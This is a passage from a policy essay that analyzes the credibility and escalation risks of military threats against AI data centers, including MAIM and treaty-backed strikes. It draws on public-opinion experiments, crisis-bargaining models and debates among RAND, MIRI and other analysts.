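Leaders under either kind of pressure will accept a higher risk of war. The defender in the earlier example, which valued resisting an attack at 20, would accept a risk of up to about 17 percent. If its leader would also lose the equivalent of 10 at home by backing down, it would accept up to 25 percent.

The evidence for audience costs is mixed. In a 2007 survey experiment by the political scientist Michael Tomz, Americans were about 16 percentage points more likely to disapprove of a president who threatened force and then did nothing than of one who stayed out from the start. But in a 2012 study of a dozen great-power crises, the historian Marc Trachtenberg found little sign that audience costs had decided any of them. Leaders usually try not to make threats they may have to abandon.

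### How much an attack hardens opinion

*Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) describes a February 2016 experiment on provocation with 1,761 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All participants read about a tense dispute over American military flights in the East China Sea. Some then read that China had deliberately shot down an American plane and killed its pilot, while a control group read nothing more.

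| To assert the American claim, would accept | No incident | Plane shot down |
|---|---|---|
| Using military force | 40% | 64% |
| At least a low risk of war with China | 42% | 58% |
| Some economic cost | 57% | 66% |
| Some American military deaths | 27% | 38% |

These shifts were six to ten times as large as the effect of telling respondents that the United States had the military advantage. But the share who would accept any risk of war, however high, rose only from 3 to 6 percent.

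Other respondents read that a Chinese plane had flown dangerously close to an American one and either narrowly missed it or hit it and killed the pilot. The Chinese conduct was nearly identical in both versions, but support for force was 46 percent after the near miss and 58 percent after the collision. When the pilot instead died in a storm on a routine patrol, respondents were no more willing to fight than the control group. An attacker who means to hit an empty building but accidentally kills a few technicians should therefore expect the public to react to the deaths rather than the intent.

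Dafoe and colleagues reviewed historical cases and concluded that incidents provoke more when they are public, intentional, damaging and especially deadly, and when nobody apologizes. A raid on a data center would be public, intentional and damaging, and the attacker would be unlikely to apologize, so it could reduce the provocation only by limiting deaths. They also point out that threats can provoke without causing harm, which may be why governments often make demands in private first.

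Mechanical Turk workers are not a random sample of Americans, and the scenario involved a military plane near China. An attack on American soil would probably have a larger effect. *Provocation, Bargaining, and War* (Cho, Haynes and Yoder, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show that provocation can also make a signal of resolve more credible, since a bluffing state would not want to face a more determined opponent.

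### How much room Chinese leaders have

Beijing often tells other governments that popular nationalism limits its ability to compromise, according to the Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, although it has extensive means of controlling public opinion. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) tested how far the claim about nationalism is true with two survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes. One used an imaginary dispute, and the other reminded respondents of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague threats that the government never carried out.

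Weiss and Dafoe also found that people approved more of their government when it presented restraint now as the way to succeed later, and that reminders of past foreign injustice made them more favorable to diplomacy. This seems to conflict with *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, in which Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that leaders who brought up foreign provocations met more disapproval if they then failed to act tough. The difference may lie in whether the leader presents past humiliation as a reason to build up strength patiently or to hit back now.

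After a strike on its data centers, a Chinese government that wanted to hold back would do best to promise an unspecified response and talk about patience. Hu Xijin's proposal to treat such a strike as a declaration of war would make this harder by turning a vague warning into an explicit threat.

*Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2018) used a 2015 survey experiment about a conflict with Japan to test how Chinese leaders might calm the public. Threatening economic sanctions instead of force, invoking China's peaceful identity, accepting UN mediation and emphasizing the economic costs of war all seemed able to reduce hostility. American military threats seemed likely to increase it. After a raid, export controls on rare earths would be an obvious sanction for Beijing to threaten. An attacker that threatened a second raid to deter retaliation could make it harder for Beijing to back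 down.

Studies of real crises agree that the Chinese government can often manage public anger. Frances Yaping Wang examined 19 Chinese territorial crises, according to the University of Notre Dame's *The Dog That Barks* (2018). She argues that Beijing used a loud media campaign in 2016 to calm militant opinion and prepare the way for a moderate policy while an international tribunal was hearing the Philippines' case against China's claims in the South China Sea. *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling* (Chubb, 2026) finds that in the 2012 standoff with the Philippines over Scarborough Shoal, online anger drew attention to China's threats, while the state's visible control of that anger reassured foreigners that the threats were conditional. *When and How China De-escalates in Crises* (Tønnesson, 2023) finds that China has tended to back down, amid heavy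 rhetoric, when a major war threatened.

These disputes, mostly about reefs, islands and borders, are good evidence that public opinion would not force Chinese leaders into a war they wanted to avoid. They are much weaker evidence of how angry people would be if foreign bombs fell on the outskirts of a Chinese city, and they are no reassurance if the leaders themselves want to retaliate.

### American opinion on cyberattacks and nuclear weapons

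The weapon an attacker uses affects how people want to respond, even when the damage is the same. In a survey described in Good Authority, a political science publication, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked almost 1,100 Americans about a cyberattack, an airstrike or a nuclear attack on critical infrastructure. When the attack killed thousands of people, 42 percent supported answering a cyberattack with airstrikes, compared with 55 percent for an airstrike and 62 percent for a nuclear attack. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of covert attacks, cites their 2019 article for the same conclusion.

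This supports the idea that the early steps of MAIM would provoke less anger than bombing. But 42 percent is still a large share, and Kreps and Das found in *Warring from the virtual to the real* that American deaths from a cyberattack greatly increased support for retaliatory airstrikes. Espionage alone seems to provoke a much weaker reaction. After American officials blamed Russia for the SolarWinds hack, which broke into government networks through a software update, only 48 percent of Americans said they had seen some or a lot of news about it, according to The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*. Among women, half wanted sanctions and 13 percent wanted a physical response.

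Americans seem more open to nuclear use than one might hope. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked them about destroying an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when a conventional one was equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. Sagan and Valentino later asked about a hypothetical ground war with Iran. At least 59 percent of respondents said they would support a president who bombed an Iranian city to end the war, whether with conventional or nuclear weapons, according to War on the Rocks.

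*The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth* (Schwartz 2024) found between 37 and 54 percent support for nuclear use in experiments in the United States and India, even when a foreign country used the weapons. Schwartz cautions that none of the targets in his scenarios had nuclear weapons and that support might be lower if they did. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Researchers at UMass Amherst found that 83 percent of Americans thought it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a civilian area, but people can hold that general view and still make an exception when a question offers a concrete military benefit.

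A nuclear response to a raid on American data centers would not save soldiers or win a battle, so the public would be unlikely to demand one. But these experiments do suggest that the public could not be relied on to stop a president who had already decided to use nuclear weapons.

### Polls in countries under attack

Few publics in nuclear-armed states have experienced attacks on their own territory, and pollsters have followed Russia's the longest. According to the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, the share of Russians who wanted peace talks fell from 58 percent in July 2024 to 50 percent in August, the month Ukrainian troops entered the Kursk region. It was 54 percent in September. A year later, after the raid on Russia's bombers, it had risen to about two-thirds. If these figures are right, the invasion hardened public opinion, but only modestly and briefly.

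The share of Russians who told Levada that using nuclear weapons in the war could be justified also rose, from 34 percent in June 2024 to 39 percent in November. In the November poll, 45 percent said it could not be justified. Russians might be more cautious about using nuclear weapons against a country that could retaliate with its own.

Wartime polls can be unreliable, especially in Russia, where people can go to prison for criticizing the army. In 2022, Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub found that 68 percent of Russians said they supported the war when asked directly, but a method that hid each person's answer put support at only about 53 percent. Respondents said how many items on a list they supported, and only half of them saw a list that included the war. Month-to-month changes in support are probably more reliable than the levels, as long as people's fear of answering stays about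 the same.

A Gallup Pakistan survey of more than 500 people just after the May 2025 ceasefire found that 96 percent thought their country had won, and 92 percent said their opinion of the army had improved. That is a large political reward for generals who retaliate. But Pakistan had already hit back by then, so the survey can't show how people would have judged the army if it had done nothing.

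India faced both kinds of pressure. After the killings in Kashmir that led to the fighting, Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised to pursue those responsible to the ends of the earth. When Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri announced the ceasefire, nationalists abused him online until he locked his account, even though India had just bombed Pakistani air bases. Each government could tell its people that it had won, which made it easier to stop fighting.

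Polls can also mislead a government considering an attack. In September 2017, Gallup found that 58 percent of Americans favored military action against North Korea if economic and diplomatic efforts failed. But as *What do Americans really think about conflict with nuclear North Korea?* (2019) points out, the question did not specify whether the action would be limited or what would happen afterwards.

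### Would people care about a data center?

Pollsters do not yet seem to have asked how people would react to an attack on an AI data center. The closest evidence is from Leal and Musgrave (2023), who randomly varied the features of hypothetical cyberattacks and asked Americans to choose a response. Respondents generally wanted to retaliate in kind, and more harshly as deaths and economic damage increased. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) reports that billions of dollars in damage led to the same level of retaliation as several deaths. Whether the target was a business, a hospital or the military mattered less.

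If this holds for bombs, destroying a data center worth several billion dollars could anger Americans even if nobody died. Few would feel as strongly about it as Chinese protesters felt about their embassy, which represented the nation, and a raid would kill far fewer people than an attack on a city. In a September 2025 poll by the news site Heatmap, only 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby, and the research group Data Center Watch estimated that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects in less than a year. Residents mostly complain about noise, water use and electricity bills.

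Opposition to data centers might make people less willing to risk a war to protect the industry. It probably would not make them accept a foreign air raid, because the bombs would fall near the homes of people who campaigned against a local data center.

The number of deaths would matter more. A finished data center may have only a few dozen people on shift at night, but the largest campuses are often still under construction, with thousands of workers on site during the day. Power cuts or hospital failures after the strike could kill others and would affect people who had never thought about AI. An attacker could reduce the anger by striking at night and sparing the surrounding power grid, but the attack would be just as public.

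### Generals, rivals, legislators and companies

Presidents and party leaders hear much more from officials than from pollsters. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared officials with the public in 162 pairs of experimental results and reported in 2022 that the two groups mostly responded in the same way, which suggests that officials would not be much calmer.

Military commanders tend to worry about the next attack. After a raid, they would argue for destroying the attacker's remaining aircraft, much as the Joint Chiefs wanted to add Cuban airfields to the target list. They can also counsel restraint if they doubt they would win. Kreps and Schneider note that American decision-makers in crisis wargames were more likely to ignore cyberattacks than to respond with military force.

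Soldiers may also hesitate over nuclear orders. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority* reports a June 2025 survey of 750 American veterans and serving personnel. In it, 44 percent said they would comply with an order to help bomb a city with a nuclear weapon, and 42 percent said they would refuse. Most respondents would never receive such an order, and the crews who might are trained to carry it out, so relying on refusals would be unwise.

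In China, Xi Jinping has removed or placed under investigation most of the generals he appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Those who remain may be reluctant to contradict him. Their reluctance would help him if he wanted restraint, but it would also leave fewer people to tell him that a reprisal might fail.

Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that many authoritarian leaders face audience costs, meaning domestic punishment for backing down from a threat, because rivals within the ruling party can punish them even when voters can't. The exception is where one man controls the security services and nobody can safely coordinate against him. The colleagues who removed Khrushchev in 1964 counted his gamble on placing missiles in Cuba among his failures. Xi, who abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and has no visible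 successor, seems safer than Khrushchev was. On Weeks's argument, he could back down with less risk of punishment.

Hawks can still cause trouble for leaders. Russian nationalists have criticized Vladimir Putin for fighting too gently, and in January 2024 a court sentenced Igor Girkin, one of the best known, to four years in prison. The Kremlin can evidently silence such critics.

American legislators have usually pushed presidents toward force immediately after an attack or a shock. On 22 October 1962, just before Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba, Senators Richard Russell and J. William Fulbright urged him to invade instead. Robert Kennedy recalled that he and the president both thought doing nothing would have led to impeachment. Three days after the attacks of September 2001, Congress authorized force with a single vote against.

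Congress can refuse to fund further fighting or require its approval, but it rarely does so in time. In June 2025, the Senate voted 53 to 47 against a resolution requiring congressional approval for more attacks on Iran. After a raid on data centers, a few members might argue that the companies had provoked it, but in the first days most would probably demand a response.

AI companies would have good reason to lobby for economic retaliation but against a war. The owner of a destroyed data center would want compensation, air defenses around its other sites and perhaps tighter limits on chip sales to the attacker. Its executives would have easy access to the president. But a longer conflict would endanger the company's remaining buildings, its overseas sites and its supply of chips from Taiwan. Firms that sell to both countries, such as Nvidia, would have even more to lose. Chinese AI companies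 have much less freedom to lobby in public, so Beijing would probably hear from them privately, if at all.

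## Whether a threat of force against a nuclear-armed state can be believed

A government that bombs a rival's data center should expect the rival's generals, and much of its public, to demand retaliation. The rival knows the government expects this, and may conclude that the government will never attack. That would defeat the purpose of most of the proposals, which is to get a state to give up a dangerous project because it believes the threat.

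Call the state making the threat the enforcer. The target has a good reason to comply if it accepts five premises:

1. The enforcer fears the project more than the war a strike might start.
2. The target knows this.
3. The strike would work.
4. The two sides could stop escalating afterward.
5. The enforcer would spare a state that complied.

### How much risk an enforcer would accept

Let *S* be the chance that a strike stops the project, *B* the benefit to the enforcer of stopping it, *C* the conventional costs (lost aircraft, dead crews, retaliation short of nuclear use) and *N* the cost of a nuclear war. The strike is worthwhile only if *S* × *B* is greater than *C* plus the added risk of nuclear war times *N*. The highest added risk the enforcer should accept is therefore

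*q* = (*S* × *B* − *C*) / *N*

The table starts from *S* = 0.5, *C* = 4 and *N* = 1,000, then changes one of them at a time. A *B* of 20 means the enforcer values stopping the project a fiftieth as much as avoiding a nuclear war, and a *B* of 200 means a fifth as much.

| Benefit of stopping the project | Highest acceptable risk | If the strike works 25% of the time | If it works 80% of the time | If conventional costs are zero | If a nuclear war costs 700 |
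|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 200 | 9.6% | 4.6% | 15.6% | 10.0% | 13.7% |

Raising *B* tenfold raises the acceptable risk sixteenfold. The other quantities matter too, but in every column an enforcer with a *B* of 20 accepts a risk of at most slightly more than 1 percent, while one with a *B* of 200 accepts more than 4 percent. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view might put *B* above the cost of a nuclear war. With a *B* of 2,000, the enforcer should strike at almost any risk under the formula.

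### What the target has to guess

The target can estimate most of these quantities. It knows its own air defenses and how many data centers it has, so it may know *S* better than the enforcer does. Both sides have a rough idea of how much damage a nuclear war would do. But *B* depends on what the enforcer's leaders believe about AI, so the target has to guess it.

Suppose both governments think a raid would carry a 3 percent risk of nuclear war. The enforcer should then strike only if *B* is at least 68. If the target thinks there is a 20 percent chance that *B* is 200 and an 80 percent chance that it is 20, it will put the chance of a strike at 20 percent. It could believe this even if the enforcer's leaders were terrified and had already decided to attack.

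The leaders could say how frightened they are, but a government that only wanted to hold a rival back would say the same. Delaney explains in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that if two states agreed about who would win a war, both would do better to settle on those terms without fighting. They may fail to settle because each has private information about its ability and desire to fight, and a reason to misrepresent it. China has also issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, as Delaney notes elsewhere, so Washington might mistake a real one for a bluff.

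A government could show its fear more convincingly by halting its own frontier projects first. Suppose 80 percent of frightened governments would do this and only 5 percent of other governments would. A target that initially saw a one-in-five chance that the government was frightened should raise that estimate to four in five after seeing the halt. The halt would be informative because few governments would give up so much before getting anything in return.

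The enforcer could also promise publicly to strike, so that backing down would hurt its leaders politically at home. If that political damage were 20, the less frightened enforcer would accept a risk of 2.6 percent instead of 0.6 percent, still short of the 3 percent in the example. The promise would also make it harder to cancel a strike that now looked too dangerous.

### Threats that leave something to chance

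American strategists had a similar problem during the Cold War, because it was hard to believe that a president would start a nuclear war that would destroy his own country. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that a government can instead threaten to do something that might lead to nuclear war whether or not anyone wants one, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". He later compared two nuclear powers to climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither would jump, but either can move closer to the edge, where one might slip and pull the other down.

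A threat to bomb a data center can work because the enforcer only has to be willing to accept some chance of nuclear war over an AI project. That is easier to believe than a willingness to fight one.

Robert Powell formally modeled this kind of contest in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988). Two states take turns, and each can either back down or take a step that raises the chance of disaster. Neither knows how much the other values winning. In a much simplified version, suppose each step carries a 0.5 percent risk of a nuclear war that each side values at −1,000, and a state whose step fails will back down on its next turn. An enforcer that values winning at 20 should take the step if it sees at least a 25 percent chance that the target will back down. For a target that values its project at 50, a 10 percent chance that the enforcer will back down is enough.

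The side with more at stake can therefore persist with less hope that the other will back down, but Powell found that it does not always win. It may overestimate the other side's determination and give way first. An enforcer could fail even if it was terrified, because the target thought it was bluffing, or succeed by luck even if it cared little.

This way of making the threat believable conflicts with the hope that escalation could be stopped. If both sides expect a raid to get out of hand, the target has more to fear, but the enforcer also has more reason not to attack. Similar concerns helped persuade Kennedy not to bomb Cuba.

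### Whether a larger arsenal makes the threat stronger

Some scholars think an enforcer with more nuclear weapons could make a more believable threat. Matthew Kroenig's study of nuclear crises gives some support to this view, and in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018) he argues that such a state would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run greater risks. If a larger arsenal reduced an enforcer's losses in a war by 30 percent, the less frightened enforcer would accept a risk of 0.9 percent instead of 0.6 (last column of the table).

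Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a different result in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). They examined about 210 threats between 1918 and 2001 demanding that another state change its behavior or give something up. Threats from nuclear-armed states succeeded about a fifth of the time, compared with about a third for other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear weapons are good for defending what a state has but poor for taking things from others, partly because the state making the threat usually has too little at stake to justify using them.

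Kroenig counts a state as winning a crisis if it achieved its basic goals, even if it only wanted to keep what it had, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for change. Telling China or the United States to close an AI project is a demand for change, so Sechser and Fuhrmann's study is more relevant to the enforcer, although most of the states threatened in it had no nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers may also make harder demands than other states, which would lower their success rate.

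Whether a threat of force is believed probably depends more on the size of the demand than on the number of warheads. In 1969, Soviet hints of an attack on China's nuclear sites helped bring Beijing to border talks, but China did not give up its nuclear weapons.

### Whether losing the project is threat enough

Theorists distinguish deterrence by denial, in which a state expects its project to fail, from deterrence by punishment, in which it expects retaliation to outweigh the benefits of success. MAIM, which rests on threats to sabotage an AI project, is mainly a form of denial. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do much to stop a determined state. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restore an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges,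 probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both but stopped neither, though he admits that the sample is small.

Bombing has similar limits, because a large country could lose most of its compute and still have enough left for a slower training run. RAND's Michael Mazarr goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. That seems to understate what American bombers and missiles can do, but a campaign of that size would no longer be limited.

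A second difficulty arises even if the strike would work. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, pointed out that a state loses about as much by halting its AI program as by having a rival destroy it. Suppose the target values its project at 50, thinks the enforcer would attack half the time, and expects half of such attacks to succeed. It loses 12.5 on average if it refuses to stop and 50 if it complies. Complying is the better choice only if an attack would also do the target at least 75 in other damage.

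A 7.5 percent risk of nuclear war would add that much to the target's expected loss, but only the more frightened enforcer in the table would accept so high a risk. If the target were certain of an attack, a 2.5 percent risk would be enough, which is still about four times what the less frightened enforcer would accept. So a threat against the project alone gives the target little reason to stop. The threat becomes effective when the target also fears a larger war, but the enforcer fears that war too.

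In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja accept that sabotage might not stop a state determined to build superintelligence. They think the threat would still be useful because the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. If the state carried on despite demands for openness and a series of smaller attacks, others would also learn that its intentions were hostile. These benefits are real but much smaller than those of a shutdown.

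### Whether a state that complied would be spared

Schelling stressed in *Arms and Influence* that a threat needs a matching promise. A guard who threatens to shoot a man if he takes another step must also convince the man that he won't shoot if the man stands still. Otherwise the man has no reason to stop.

Governments considering disarmament have reason to doubt promises that they won't be attacked if they disarm. Libya agreed in December 2003 to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited this as proof that they were right to keep their weapons. In June 2025, Israel began bombing Iran two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman.

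AI makes it harder to believe a promise to spare a country that complies, because the country making the promise may become much stronger afterwards. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two main difficulties. The balance of power may shift so far that a penalty that looks large today would no longer matter to the country facing it. Intentions may also change, either because new leaders take office or because the same leaders become more ambitious once they can dominate others.

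A simple model shows how the chance that a government's intentions will change affects a rival's decision to fight. The rival can fight now, with a loss of *c*, or wait and accept a probability *p* that the government, though it now means well, later turns aggressive and inflicts a loss of *V*. Waiting is better only if *p* is less than *c*/*V*. If domination would be five times as bad as war, the rival should wait only if it thinks the chance of later aggression is below 20 percent. A state told to close its AI project while the enforcer kept building would face a similar choice, because refusing would risk war and complying would risk domination.

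In Patell and Guest's model, a government cannot show that it will keep its promise by spending money it would lose whether or not it did, because an aggressive government gains even more from avoiding the war and would spend the money too. A penalty for breaking the promise can work only if it is larger than the gains from domination. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible if rivals doubt that AI will give anyone a decisive advantage. Those doubts would also make the rivals less likely to attack.

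Hendrycks and Khoja's argument weakens the case for threatening a rival's AI work while continuing one's own. They write that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them" and that Russia would take no comfort from American promises. If they are right, China could not trust an America that bombed Chinese data centers, or threatened to, while continuing its own work. An enforcer that also stopped would need much less trust from its rival. Delaney similarly expects that Washington would accept a slowdown under a Chinese threat more readily if Beijing slowed down too.

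### The dispute over MAIM

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates how likely threats of sabotage are to hold back an American project. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he puts the chance that China would act, delaying American AI by at least six months, at 60 percent. If China acted, he sees a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen.

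If each of these guesses were ten points higher, the result would be 39 percent, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15 percent. Delaney also notes that the steps affect each other, since China would be less likely to act if it expected Washington to escalate. His 60 percent for Chinese action covers everything from cyberattacks to nuclear explosions, and he thinks the severe options are much less likely than the mild ones. So on his view, the chance that a threat of missile strikes would restrain the United States must be well below 25 percent.

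In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that make nuclear deterrence effective. They think MAIM clearly lacks four of them: an obvious red line, a visible attack, certainty about who is responsible, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether it has the other three: the ability to hit back after an attack, confidence that hitting back would succeed, and a low risk of losing control of the weapon.

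Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong test. In nuclear deterrence a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts before its rival's project is finished, so it does not need a secure means of retaliation and can stay anonymous. That is a fair reply for covert sabotage, but it helps less with an airstrike, because everyone would know who had bombed the data center and the attacker would have to worry about how the rival would respond.

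The argument over red lines is the hardest to settle. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, so a developer can keep advancing without crossing an obvious line. Hendrycks proposes "intelligence recursion" as the red line, meaning that thousands of AI systems design their successors without human help. Abecassis replies that this would come very late and might happen too fast for anyone to react. He also argues that MAIM's verification plan is circular, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

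Hendrycks and Khoja say most forecasts allow months or years between the start of recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that red lines can be vague. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and although nobody knows exactly where the limit is, no one has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because everyone would see a blackout in Chicago, but outsiders could miss a company handing its research over to machines. A vague red line is easier to enforce when everyone can see the act it is meant to prevent. AI companies already hand more and more of their own research to their models, and no one has shown at what point a foreign government should strike.

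Mazarr and his RAND colleagues worry most about mistakes. They think each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would cause such fears, with or without MAIM, and that they propose openness, inspections and an agreed escalation ladder to reduce them. They are right that the danger exists without their proposal, but a promise to attack would put a government under more pressure to act on doubtful intelligence.

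Wildeford and Delaney say that threats of retaliation could also deter the saboteur. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, and they read it as covering a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with mild sabotage, which lets a state show its resolve in stages. This probably makes the early threats more credible, but it does not make a threat to bomb much more credible, because a rival that has absorbed several cyberattacks may expect the next attack to be another cyberattack.

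### When a preventive attack becomes likely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, examines when leaders might attack over AGI. It applies several variables that push states toward preventive war to three scenarios. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms. It finds that an attack by a state that already has AGI and wants to remain the only one is relatively more likely than an attack meant to stop a rival from getting it first.

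Burdette and Demelash's result is nearly the reverse of what many advocates of MAIM have in mind. In the advocates' usual example, China is behind and threatens an American project. The result points more toward an American government that has AGI attacking a Chinese project to keep its lead. Plausible reasons are that the leading country might expect AGI to help it win the fight, and would know from its own success that AGI was possible. The target would then have the least reason to believe that complying would make it safe, since the enforcer would be attacking to preserve its dominance.

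Leaders' beliefs about AI matter as much as its actual capabilities. The newsletter Import AI concluded from the RAND study that officials who learn how powerful AI may become could also become more willing to attack. In the formula, telling them about the danger raises *B*, which makes the threat more credible but also makes a strike more likely.

### Riding out the transition

Several proposals published in 2026 aim to make such threats unnecessary. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defenses against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The goal is for the country to avoid disaster whichever way the technology develops, rather than to win the race to AGI at all costs or slow it down. The idea comes from the Cold War, when each superpower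 became less afraid of a surprise attack once it was confident it could survive one and respond.

Mazarr proposes a similar plan, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, gather better intelligence on AI, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and protect their societies against AI-enabled attacks. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation. Patell and Guest's restraint would fit alongside this plan. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) would too, since its game models suggest that shared dangers such as misuse or misaligned AI could create conditions for cooperation.

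These strategies depend on AI advancing gradually. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many uneven steps, none of which gives one country total control. He concedes that leaders who believed otherwise might still attack. Resilience also does little for someone who fears an AI system that escapes human control, since a country cannot recover from extinction.

Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden AI facilities so that a first strike could not succeed. This would lower *S* and discourage attackers, but it would also make it harder for inspectors to check a future agreement to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja would instead keep large data centers visible and vulnerable. A government has some reason to prefer their approach if it thinks a treaty is possible, and more reason to follow Mazarr's if it has given up on one.

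### A strike backed by a treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares propose force only to uphold an international ban. This changes the five premises, although not equally.

| Premise | Strike by one state acting alone | Strike by members of a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| The enforcer fears the project more than the war | Hard to tell apart from wanting to keep a rival behind | Members have halted their own projects, which is costly evidence of fear |
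| The target knows this | It has to rely on the enforcer's words | It has seen the halt and may have helped negotiate the rules |
| The strike would work | The attacker must find and hit many sites | Chip tracking may leave only one or a few illegal sites |
| Escalation could stop | Two rivals, each counting its own losses | A narrower aim and more mediators, but more states involved |
| Compliance brings safety | The target falls behind an enforcer that keeps building | The target stops along with everyone else |

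A treaty would help most with the problem of trust. It would also allow a smaller strike, with fewer deaths and less damage to air defenses. If chip tracking raised the chance of success from 50 to 80 percent, the more frightened enforcer in the earlier table would accept a risk of 15.6 percent, up from 9.6 percent. Even then, the less frightened one would accept only 1.2 percent.

A threat from a group of countries can also be less believable than a threat from one. The target would probably retaliate against whichever country launched the aircraft, so each member would prefer that another carry out the strike. Once the target threatened nuclear retaliation, governments that signed the treaty out of fear of AI might fear war more, and the target would have good reason to test whether they did.

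International law would not make the decision to use force much easier. Under the UN Charter, states may use force in self-defense against an armed attack or with the approval of the Security Council. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Members involved in a dispute have to abstain only on measures for settling it peacefully, so the United States, China and Russia, all permanent members, could each veto a resolution authorizing force against itself. The Council approved the defense of South Korea in 1950 only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings.

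Diplomats have found one way around the veto. Under the Security Council resolution that accompanied the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto would bring them back. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. But it covered sanctions, not bombing, and Iran is not a permanent member of the Council. China or the United States might accept such a clause if it applied equally to everyone, but it is hard to imagine either agreeing in advance to let others bomb its territory.

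States sometimes attack without Security Council approval, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in June 2025. Approval matters more to other governments deciding whether to lend their bases, open their airspace or join sanctions. A treaty with many members could win some of that support even without the Council. If a signatory cheated, the other members could at least say that it had broken its word.

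A state that never joined the treaty would have no obligations under it, and a member could probably withdraw lawfully, as the United States did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. The remaining members would then have to threaten a nuclear-armed state that had not violated the treaty.
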